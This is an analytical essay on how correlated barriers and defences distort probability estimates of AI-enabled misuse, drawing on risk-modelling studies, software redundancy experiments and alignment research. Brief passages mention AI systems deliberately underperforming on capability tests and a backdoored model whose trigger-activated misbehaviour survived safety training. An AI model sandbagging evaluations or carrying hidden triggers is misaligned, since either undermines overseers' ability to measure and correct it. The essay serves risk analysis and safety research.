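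The uplift estimates depend on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 vulnerabilities from real software. The team asked experts to estimate an attacker's chance of succeeding at a tactic with help from an AI system, assuming that a particular task was the hardest the system could reliably solve. The team repeated the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to link benchmark scores to probabilities.

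In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance of success at one step of an attack on a large company, the development and deployment of malware. The baseline was 25%. The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the AI systems of the time and at 40 to 65% with a system that could solve the whole benchmark.

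The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, in which mid-level (OC3) attackers use ransomware against a small company. That model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence. This was a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again.

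Human experts were too slow and expensive for the other eight models, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans'. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total uplift was in places more than ten times higher. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low, so agreement on the separate steps is weak evidence of agreement on the total.

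With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, and small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large reduction in risk. Part of the fall may therefore come from how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

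### Conditioning on the previous step

Write s_i for success at the i-th tactic and B for the benchmark result. Murray and colleagues start from the chain rule, which makes each tactic's probability conditional on all the earlier ones. They then ask experts for something simpler:

P(s) = ∏ P(s_i | s_{i−1}, B)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the tactics are multiplied. Each term is conditional on the previous tactic and the benchmark result, but not on anything earlier. Murray and colleagues say this gives the same probability for the whole attack as conditioning on every earlier tactic, because the attack fails if any tactic fails.

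Conditioning each step's probability only on success at the previous step is enough if success at a step means completing that step and every step before it. An attacker who has completed the third step has then completed the first two, so conditioning on the third includes the others. But if success means only doing that step well, the fact that any failure ends the attack doesn't show that conditioning on the previous step is enough, because earlier successes may also help predict the next one.

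The mix of capable and ordinary actors is a counterexample in which a failure at any barrier also ends the attempt. Getting past one barrier raises the chance of getting past any other from 0.1 to 0.325, so one-step conditioning gives 0.1 × 0.325³ = 0.0034. The true joint probability is 0.0092, so this estimate is 2.7 times too low, though much closer than the 0.0001 given by independence. Of all the actors who could get past screening, 55% are capable. Of those who also got past acquisition, 93% are. The one-step figure for execution is based on the first group, but only the second group reaches that barrier.

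The error grows with the length of the chain and with the differences between the actors. The table compares the original mix with a narrower one, in which half the actors pass each barrier with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4. All the numbers are invented.

| Actors | Barriers | Independence | One-step conditioning | True joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten at 0.55, the rest at 0.05 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 291 | 1 in 109 |
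| One in ten at 0.55, the rest at 0.05 | 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 247,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Half at 0.6, half at 0.4 | 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 13 |
| Half at 0.6, half at 0.4 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 719 | 1 in 325 |

With ten barriers, one-step conditioning gives an estimate that is 63 times too low for the original mix and 2.2 times too low for the narrower mix. The second error is small compared with the other uncertainties in such an estimate.

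The experts may still have given the right figures. An expert asked about removing data from a network, given that the attacker has already moved through it, will probably picture an attacker who also broke in. The instructions in the earlier pilot also referred to completing all the prior steps. This argument is weaker when attackers carry out the tactics in a different order from the formula, a possibility Murray and colleagues allow for.

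The question for each step could include the full condition, "given that the attacker has completed every earlier step". This would require no extra estimates, because a chain of pass-or-fail steps needs one estimate per step either way. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give computational reasons for not making every factor conditional on every other, but those reasons don't apply here.

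### What the scenarios hold fixed

Each scenario covers one class of actor, so it never averages amateurs with state agencies. The remaining variation within a class is closer to the narrow mix in the table than to the wide one. Both features remove much of the dependence that would otherwise distort the product.

All the estimates assume an AI system with the same benchmark result, and the models also assume that every attacker has full access to it. Because AI access doesn't vary within a calculation, it can't be a hidden common cause. Uncertainty about AI capability can be added afterwards by weighting the different benchmark results. This is the right order because one AI system helps at many steps.

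Because the models assume full access, they also can't be used to estimate the effect of safeguards. Murray and colleagues left out a factor for access because recent reports suggested that determined attackers could get around the safeguards on leading systems. They propose adding the factor later as a multiplier, but this would treat safeguards as an extra barrier to the attack, even though an attacker can also go ahead without AI.

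The same problem arises for a single step in the pilot study, where Murray and colleagues split the chance of success into the chance of success given access to the AI system and the chance of access, and asked only about the first. The product of the two leaves out attackers who succeed without access, and the baseline for that step was 25%. If half the attackers had access and succeeded 35% of the time, and the rest succeeded at the baseline rate, the product would be 17.5%, but the true chance of success would be 30%. An analyst who split every step this way would also multiply by the chance of access at each step, although an attacker gets access once for the whole attack.

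Treating each tactic as a pass or a fail ignores how well the intruder succeeded. An intruder may get into a network but leave traces that make later steps harder. An estimate that conditions each step on all the earlier ones accounts for this by averaging over good and bad successes, but one that conditions only on the previous step loses information about the traces after one more step. For example, if half of intruders got in quietly and pass each of three later steps with probability 0.9, while the rest left traces and pass each with probability 0.5, the chance of passing all three is 43%. Conditioning only on the previous step gives 40%, and assuming independence gives 34%.

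Repeated tactics are difficult for a different reason. An attacker may have to move between machines several times, and a method that worked once will probably work again. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability that covers all uses of a tactic. This keeps the dependence between uses in the estimate, but each expert has to work it out in their head.

These models keep defences nearly fixed. Murray and colleagues left out new defences that AI might make possible, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. One improvement in defence could weaken an attacker at several tactics at once, so leaving out such improvements omits a common cause that favours defenders.

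### Uncertainty shared across the estimates

Dependence can also come from the analyst's own ignorance. Imagine that all attackers are alike and the four barriers really are independent, but the analyst doesn't know how strong they are. Either every pass-through probability is 0.02 or every one is 0.18, with equal odds. The average for each barrier is 0.10, as in the running example. The average joint probability is

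(0.02^4 + 0.18^4) / 2 = 0.000525

which is more than five times the 0.0001 that comes from multiplying the averages. If the analyst learned that one barrier was weak, they would know that the others were weak too.

If a nuclear safety analyst is unsure how often a type of valve fails, that uncertainty applies to every valve of that type in a plant. The average chance that two of them both fail is therefore higher than the square of the average chance that one fails. Nuclear safety analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan drew attention to it in 1981.

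The arithmetic is the same as for a mix of actors, with possible states of the world in place of types of actor. The difference is that research could show whether the barriers are strong or weak, but could not make a mixed population uniform. Until the barriers' strength is known, the true figure could be either 1 in 953 or 1 in 6.25 million. A decision-maker would want to see both, because the average of 0.000525, or about 1 in 1,900, describes neither case.

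Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem when they combine their experts' estimates. They use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and multiplies the values. In each round, all the values come from one expert. Experts who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the next, and this method preserves that correlation. For example, if one of two experts answered 0.02 for each of four barriers and the other answered 0.18, the simulation would average about 0.000525. Drawing each barrier's value from a randomly chosen expert would instead average 0.0001.

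The simulation fits a probability curve to each of an expert's estimates and, once the benchmark result is fixed, draws from each curve separately. This loses any connection between the expert's doubts about different estimates. An expert who thinks that company defences are either good throughout or bad throughout cannot express this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists copulas as a possible remedy. These are functions that join separate probability curves with a chosen amount of dependence. The SaferAI team considered them but left them out for simplicity.

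Multiplying best guesses causes a related error. People asked for a central figure tend to give the most likely value, which is lower than the average when the uncertainty is mostly upwards. An expert might think 5% the most likely figure for each of four barriers, even though the average of the values they consider possible is 10%. The product of the best guesses is then 1 in 160,000, one-sixteenth of the product of the averages. Murray and colleagues avoid this by fitting the curves before multiplying.

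An error shared by all the inputs would matter even more. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues discuss tests that understate what an AI system can do because the testers made too little effort or the system deliberately underperformed. The estimates for every step in every scenario would then all be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if modelled, would outweigh any other factor. If it made each of seven steps look 20% less likely than it is, the estimated joint probability would be 79% too low.

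### Three barriers to bioterrorism

In his report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti also multiplies factors, but he handles dependence between them mostly by judgement. He considers attacks by individuals or very small groups and identifies three technical barriers: choosing a pathogen that would cause an epidemic, doing the laboratory work, and handling operations, which include obtaining materials and escaping detection. For each barrier, he defines a test result that would show AI had lowered it.

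His six factors include separate figures for three groups of people with enough money: about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million other science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. The groups differ in ability and in how often he expects their members to try. Together, his figures give about a 1% chance a year of an attempt by somebody able to build a virus. Multiplying the averages for all 220 million people would give about 0.2%. The first group is less than a thousandth of the total but accounts for about two thirds of the risk, because he rates its members both much more capable and more likely to try.

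Within each group, he must decide how laboratory and operational success are related. Several reviewers of an early draft told him that people who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually able or determined, so they should also do better operationally. He agreed. His methods suggested an operational success rate of around 20% for novices in general, and he says he raised it to 50% for those who would also succeed in the laboratory. To keep the model simple, he made this adjustment instead of using a formal correlation. However, his table of assumptions gives 26%, with a range from 10% to 70%. Using 50% instead of 26% would change the result for novices by about a factor of two, which is small compared with his uncertainty about how many people would try.

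An estimate for one barrier can easily ignore whether the attacker has already passed the earlier ones. In a survey Righetti used, the median expert gave science graduates a 10% chance of getting past one operational barrier. The question covered graduates in general rather than only those who had already succeeded in the laboratory, so Righetti treats the answer as a lower limit. He also calculates that fourteen laboratory steps with a 3% error rate each would give a 65% chance of overall success, and notes that this figure is too low because it treats the steps as independent.

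Persistence affects the estimate in the same way. Righetti combined the survey's answers on how long people would keep trying with its answers on how likely they were to succeed after that time. Fewer than one in ten would persist for a year, but those who did would account for 63% of the graduates' laboratory successes. Those who succeed go on to the operational barrier, where their determination may also help them.

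His final estimate is a 0.15% chance a year of an epidemic from such an attack, rising to 1.0% if AI crossed the laboratory and operational thresholds and nobody took further precautions. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They estimated the separate factors and also made overall judgements, which don't require assuming that the factors are independent. But they were reviewing his report at the time, so their agreement is only partly independent evidence. Murray and colleagues have the same worry about their own reviewers, who saw finished models before suggesting changes.

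### Costs, thresholds and safety cases

The methodology paper describes several other approaches, which differ in whether they need a joint probability at all. Wisakanto and colleagues use a chain of three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it given that it exists, and that harm follows given the misuse. They place the estimates in broad bands instead of giving exact figures. Their formula conditions correctly, but with only three stages, most of the dependence between particular barriers falls within the last probability, where the estimator has to account for it.

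Rodriguez and colleagues avoid the joint probability by estimating what each step of a cyber attack costs the attacker and how much AI reduces that cost. The expected cost of completing all the steps is the sum of their expected costs, whether or not the steps are independent. However, a lower cost does not correspond to a definite probability of success. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because cost estimates have to convert time, money and knowledge into one unit.

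AI developers mostly avoid numerical risk estimates too. Their safety frameworks usually set capability thresholds and require specific safeguards once a system reaches one. This approach needs no independence assumption, but, as Murray and colleagues complain, it also doesn't estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to adopt safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. Some researchers have proposed attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combining them. Murray and colleagues point out that simple ways of doing this often depend on a doubtful assumption of independence, and that confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it.

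The effect of assuming independence depends on how the claims support the conclusion. Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Without any assumption about dependence, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95% (the Fréchet bounds). If the claims tend to be true together, the case is stronger than the 60% figure suggests. If the case rests instead on several layers of safeguards, any one of which would prevent the harm, a developer who assumes independence will be too optimistic when the layers tend to fail together. A real safety case may contain both structures.

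## Measured dependence between defences

Software engineers have studied whether redundant defences fail together for longer than anyone else, using N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. In this method, a computer runs several separately written versions of a program on each input and takes the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two of them fail on the same input. The method's designers assumed that versions fail independently, as analysts assume of barriers when they multiply the probabilities of getting past each one. An input corresponds to an attempt, and a version that fails on it corresponds to a barrier that lets the attempt through.

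### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption on 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. The students worked alone from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object.

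Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. Three or more would have been expected to fail together on less than one input, but did so on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

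A program can be much more likely to fail on inputs that defeat another program than on inputs in general. One program from Virginia failed on 0.23% of all inputs, but on 94 of the 97 inputs that defeated a particular program from Irvine. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only about one in 4.5 million inputs. Other pairs came close to independence. The least reliable program and one of the Virginia programs failed together on 15 inputs, compared with the 11 expected under independence.

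Students often made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. When asked which parts were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

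### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had used casual methods and tested their programs too little, and that experiments with a more rigorous procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had given different results. In one of these, the teams removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

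In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough to test it, because programs with different faults can fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Misuse barriers can also fail together without sharing a component, so an analyst who looks only for shared components can underestimate the dependence.

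*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), by a NASA-led team that included Kelly, is the best evidence against the critics. The team tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Voting still greatly reduced failures. The average program failed on 60 of every 10,000 inputs, while three programs voting together failed on 2.

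Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for one particular problem, but later writers often cited them as proof that separate versions are useless. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) used the original data to correct this misreading in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*. If a system pairs one program from each university and fails only when both do, it fails 30 times as often as independence predicts, but 64 times less often than a single program. An extra barrier can likewise be worth adding even when the product of the pass-through probabilities is badly wrong.

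Popov and colleagues warn against applying either ratio elsewhere. Suppose that better methods made both programs 100 times more reliable. The pair would fail about once in a billion uses if it still failed 30 times as often as independence predicts, but about once in ten million if it were still 64 times more reliable than a single program. There is no theory for deciding which ratio, if either, would stay the same.

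### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which are tools that use a language model to write, run and correct software. The agents ran 23 models, and each combination of agent and model had to produce one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

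The table compares the two experiments. The voting figures are averages over all possible sets of three versions, and the predictions for voting follow from the published failure rates.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Failures of the average version, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed, if independent | 126 | 115 |
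| Inputs on which two or more versions failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Failures of three versions voting, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Failures of three versions voting, observed | about 40 | 131 |

Agent programs had 3.7 times as many joint failures as independence predicts, and student programs had ten times as many, so the agents look less dependent by this measure. They look more dependent when three programs vote. A vote among three student programs failed about 35 times as often as independence predicts, and a vote among three agent programs failed about 400 times as often.

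The count gives this misleading impression because an input on which two versions fail adds as much to it as one on which 18 fail. The results closely fit a pattern in which 18 versions all failed on the same 419 inputs and there were few other joint failures. Any three versions that include two of these 18 would fail on all 419 inputs, which alone gives an average of 131.

One unreliable version also distorted the comparison. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so it would often fail together with another version by chance alone, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures. Among the 13 Pascal versions, which did not include it, independence predicts 2.7 joint failures, but there were 419, or 155 times as many. The ratio of observed to predicted joint failures therefore depends heavily on which versions or barriers an analyst includes.

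The most common mistake was again geometric. Two parts of the specification involve the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues also found that the specification defines angles ambiguously, which caused errors in some versions.

Using different agents helped only a little. Among pairs of versions that had both failed at least once, 34 of the 52 from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 from different agents. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures by two thirds, mostly by outvoting the rare bad versions. The worst set of three failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single version failed on 10,469. Voting could not remove a mistake that 18 of the versions shared.

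### Errors that language models share

A single specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI systems. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If two solutions fail independently, the number of tests they both fail should be the number expected by chance, given how many each fails.

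On ordinary tests, about 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. The share rose to 72% on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. This matches the covariance formula for actors who differ in skill, because edge cases are hard for most programs just as capable actors are hard for most barriers to stop.

Majority voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the solutions had failed independently, reliability would have risen to about 0.95, so voting achieved 44% of that gain. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24%. Changing the programming language or the prompt made little difference. Mixing models made a larger difference, but even the least similar pair of models failed together more often than they would by chance.

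Such results may arise because the models share blind spots or because some tests are hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of separately written programs. To separate these explanations, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM* (2026) compares models on tasks of equal difficulty. Shared blind spots are also likely. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' work, lists overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts as reasons to doubt independence.

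Defences may fail together because they share a blind spot or because some cases are hard for all of them. Both kinds of joint failure let attempts through, so the cause doesn't matter for estimating a joint probability, but it does matter for the remedy. Replacing one model with a very different one could remove a shared blind spot, but it would not make a hard case easier. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases to limit the effect of difficulty, but difficulty also varies within each category, so their figures probably reflect both causes.

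Findings differ on whether more capable models make more varied mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as capability rose. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models' errors were less similar to those of other models, although several solutions from one strong model still tended to fail together. The two groups used different measures and tasks, so both findings may be right.

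Standards for checking critical software treat a reviewer as independent if it has separate staff, management and funding. Ghanem hypothesizes that two organizations that meet those conditions may still overlook the same flaws if they use the same AI model, or models trained on the same public data. Nobody has yet measured this for AI systems that write, defend and attack the same software. The hypothesis would also apply to misuse barriers if suppliers and police came to rely on similar models to pick out suspicious behaviour. The defenders' AI would then be a common cause of barrier failures, as attackers' access to AI already is.

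Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, likewise found that layered AI safeguards can miss the same cases more often than the product of their miss rates predicts.

### Security products, and doing better than independence

Combinations of security products are among the closest parallels to misuse barriers, because attackers actively try to get past them. *Research on Diversity and Software Fault Tolerance at the CSR*, an overview from the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, lists experiments with combined antivirus engines, intrusion detection systems and scanners for software vulnerabilities. As with misuse barriers, the question is what share of the attacks that get past one product also get past another. Antivirus tests, however, deal with files, not with people who must also buy materials and avoid the police.

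The centre generally advises assessing the degree of dependence case by case, which it describes as very difficult. It also cites successes with separately developed software in Airbus flight-control computers and several railway signalling systems, where many years of operation produced no reports of dangerous failures from software design errors. That record supports using separate versions, but it doesn't show that they fail independently, because very reliable versions would produce the same record even if their failures were strongly dependent.

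In principle, defences can fail together less often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Miller's model allows this when the inputs that are hard for one software version are easy for the other, as with the specialist attackers who are good at defeating only one barrier. The same applies to methods of finding faults, such as inspection and testing, if each tends to catch what the other misses. The centre lists a 2008 study that models combinations of such methods.

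Clear measurements of this effect are harder to find. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 50 of the 158 comparable pairs from different agents showed zero or negative correlation. However, two versions that each fail on 419 inputs in a million would share fewer than 0.2 failures on average if they failed independently, so pairs with no shared failures are also expected under independence. Popov and colleagues think it is prudent to expect positive dependence, because developers can't tell in advance whether their efforts to make versions different have worked. They still recommend requiring different designs and methods, since they can show mathematically that this limits the harm in the worst case.

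### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

AI developers also rely on several imperfect layers when they try to make models safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which of these layers might fail for the same reasons. They compared seven alignment techniques (methods of getting an AI system to behave as intended) against seven failure modes (conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing). They reasoned from the literature and did not test any models.

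The techniques differ widely. Two train a model on the judgements of people or of another AI system. In others, AI systems debate in front of a human judge, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, or a person builds a stronger system by splitting hard tasks among weaker ones. Another adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The last, Scientist AI, is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

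Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation. One example is a developer's unwillingness to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as lower performance. Another is a sudden jump in capability beyond the level at which a technique works. Either could defeat several techniques at once, even if the techniques had no technical details in common.

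In their example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent and 0.1 if they overlap completely. They recommend favouring research on techniques that fail in different ways from the others, even if those techniques are less reliable individually.

The analysis cannot determine where the real probability lies between those two figures. A shared failure mode could make several techniques fail together, but its effect on the joint probability depends on how often the condition occurs and how likely each technique is to fail when it does. Dung and Mai cite one experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a certain trigger. Three standard safety methods together could not reliably remove the behaviour. This shows joint failure against one deliberately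 planted fault, which is weak evidence about faults that arise in other ways.

Some of the techniques may be impossible to combine. Debate and task decomposition assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but developers now train most abilities first and adjust behaviour afterwards. If these two techniques can't be used alongside ones that adjust a trained model's behaviour, counting both kinds as layers in one system would overstate the protection, even if their failures were independent.

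### How far the results carry over

The software experiments are strong evidence against assuming independence by default, because Knight and Leveson, the NASA-led team, Ron and colleagues, and Nogueira and colleagues all rejected independence. They are much weaker evidence about how much to adjust a misuse estimate. The thirtyfold ratio from Knight and Leveson's pairs can't apply to two barriers that each let through 10% of attempts, because the Fréchet limit for such a pair is only ten times the product of their failure rates. Ratios can reach thirty only when individual failures are rarer.

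Misuse barriers might be less dependent on each other than programs are, because programs written to one specification do the same job, while screening and a hard technical task demand different things of an attacker. They might also be more dependent, because inputs in these experiments were random, whereas an attacker can look for a route on which several barriers are weak. Nobody knows which difference matters more.

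Confirming a low joint probability directly would also take a very large experiment. In the running example, independence predicts one success in 10,000 attempts. Even if nobody succeeded, an experimenter would need about 30,000 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than that. Butler and Finelli of NASA make a stronger claim about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare, and that the arguments for taking it as given are too weak.

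Data on screening, policing and technical difficulty for the same actors are scarce. The laboratory trial of novices followed each person through several tasks, but all the tasks belonged to the execution barrier. End-to-end tests of AI systems on simulated networks cover more steps but include no active defender. In real cases, most people whom a supplier turns away never reach the technical task, so nobody learns whether they could have done it. Police records cover mainly the plots that the police found.

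## Calculating a joint probability without assuming independence

Nuclear engineers faced this problem when estimating the chance of human error. A plant may stay safe as long as an operator reopens either of two valves after maintenance, but an operator who forgets one may forget both. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), written for the US nuclear regulator, describes an extreme case in which the valves are so close together that an operator who forgets one always forgets the other. If the chance of forgetting each valve is 1 in 100, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of forgetting both, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

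Swain and Guttmann recommend getting conditional probabilities from records of people doing both tasks many times, and judging them directly where there are no records. They also offer a model with a few standard levels of dependence. Analysts of misuse have no such records, so they must rely on judgement, a model or partial measurements, as the methods below do. All the inputs to these methods are invented, and any method that needs an average for each barrier uses the running example's 10%.

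### Asking experts the conditional question

The most direct method is to ask experts for the conditional probabilities in the chain rule, but the wording of the questions matters. An expert asked "How likely are the police to find somebody planning this?" may think of a typical plotter. A better question is: "Picture 100 people who have obtained what they need, satisfied the supplier and finished the technical work. How many would the police find before they did any harm?" It helps to ask first who these 100 people are, how long they have been at work and who has dealt with them, because an expert who has just described trained professionals is less likely to give a figure for amateurs.

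A recent method from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, follows a similar order. The analyst identifies how one human failure changes the conditions for the next task, works out which parts of that task the change affects, and then calculates a new probability. In a misuse estimate, the analyst would ask what getting past one barrier reveals about the actor and what it changes. An actor who has passed screening is probably more convincing than most, but has also left a record with a supplier.

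Swain and Guttmann show how much a conditional estimate can change the result. A technician sets up test equipment and uses it to check three safety settings. The chance of a faulty set-up is 1 in 100, and a faulty set-up makes all three settings look wrong. They assume that the technician will adjust the first setting without suspicion. When the second also looks wrong, he will stop and recheck the equipment 90% of the time, but if he doesn't, he will adjust the third as well. The chance of getting all three wrong is

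0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001

Treating the three settings as separate mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in 100, would have given one in a million.

If the expert's answers match the earlier count of 10,000 attempts (10%, 30%, 50% and 60%), the joint probability is 0.009.

Extra questions can test whether an expert's answers are consistent. If 10% of attempts would get past acquisition, 10% of all attempts would get past screening, and 30% of those that get past acquisition would also get past screening, then about 7.8% of those stopped at acquisition would have got past screening, because 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.078 ≈ 0.1. An expert who estimates 2% instead of 7.8% has contradicted one of the earlier answers. The analyst can also ask about the barriers in reverse order, since the product of the probabilities should be the same.

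The weakness, which Yudkowsky described, is that people who only imagine a surprising success change their minds too little. Experts also have less experience to draw on at each later barrier, because few have met anybody who got past three. The last conditional probability is therefore the least reliable, although it affects the joint probability as much as the first.

### Splitting attempts by skill and AI access

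Swain and Guttmann then refined the technician example by separating two kinds of faulty set-up. Half cause a small error, which the technician treats as before, and half cause a large error, which makes him suspicious 90% of the time at the first setting and 99% of the time at the second. Calculating each case separately and adding the results gives about 0.0005, half the original estimate.

The earlier examples with mixed actors applied the same method to people, multiplying within each group before averaging by each group's share of attempts, but they split attempts by either skill or AI access. The example below splits them by both. AI access adds 0.10 to everyone's chance of passing each barrier, and the average over all attempts is still 10%.

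| Group | Share of attempts | Chance at each barrier | Chance of passing all four | Contribution to the joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, no AI access | 72% | 0.05 | 0.000006 | 0.000005 |
| Unskilled, AI access | 18% | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Skilled, no AI access | 8% | 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.0012 |
| Skilled, AI access | 2% | 0.45 | 0.041 | 0.0008 |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.10 on average | | 0.0021 |

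The joint probability is 21 times the independent estimate. Splitting the same attempts by skill alone would have given 0.0019, and splitting them by AI access alone 0.00024. An analyst who can make only one split should therefore choose the characteristic that most affects people's chances of success. Here that is skill, but it would be AI access if AI helped more than training does. A Bayesian network, the tool SaferAI uses, can do the same calculation with many more characteristics.

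Some dependence remains inside each group because its members still differ in ability. If half of the skilled actors without AI access had a 0.25 chance of passing each barrier and the other half had a 0.45 chance, the group's chance of passing all four would be 0.022 instead of 0.015, and the overall estimate would rise to 0.0027. An error in a database shared by suppliers and police, or a limited budget, could also link the barriers. An analyst can account for the remaining dependence by asking for conditional estimates within each group, or by applying one of the models below to each group instead of to the whole population.

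Finer groups leave less dependence within each group but need more estimates. The four groups need 16 probabilities and three shares of attempts, and the result depends mostly on the small groups, about which least is known. If skilled actors made 5% of the attempts instead of 10%, the joint probability would roughly halve. The group figures must also average to any measured overall rate, so data such as a supplier's refusal records can help correct them.

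### The beta-factor model

A shared cause may matter more than differences between people. Nuclear engineers have had guidelines for such cases since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture notes by Rausand and Lundteigen. The simplest model, which an international standard for safety systems (IEC 61508) also suggests, has one extra input, β, which is the fraction of each component's failures whose cause makes every component fail at once.

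If each barrier has a pass-through probability Q, the shared cause lets an attempt past all the barriers with probability βQ. The other failures are independent and happen at each barrier with probability (1 − β)Q. For four barriers, the joint probability is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)^4

With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09^4, or 0.0101. The shared cause accounts for more than 99% of that total. One attempt in 100 has some advantage that works against all four barriers, and the chance of getting past them without it is negligible.

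Even a rare shared cause can substantially raise the joint probability. With β at 1%, the joint probability is still 0.0011. With β at 0.1%, the shared cause accounts for only 1 attempt in 10,000, but the joint probability is twice the independent estimate. With β at 10%, adding a fifth barrier subject to the same shared cause lowers the joint probability only from 0.01007 to 0.01001, while removing the shared cause would lower it a hundredfold.

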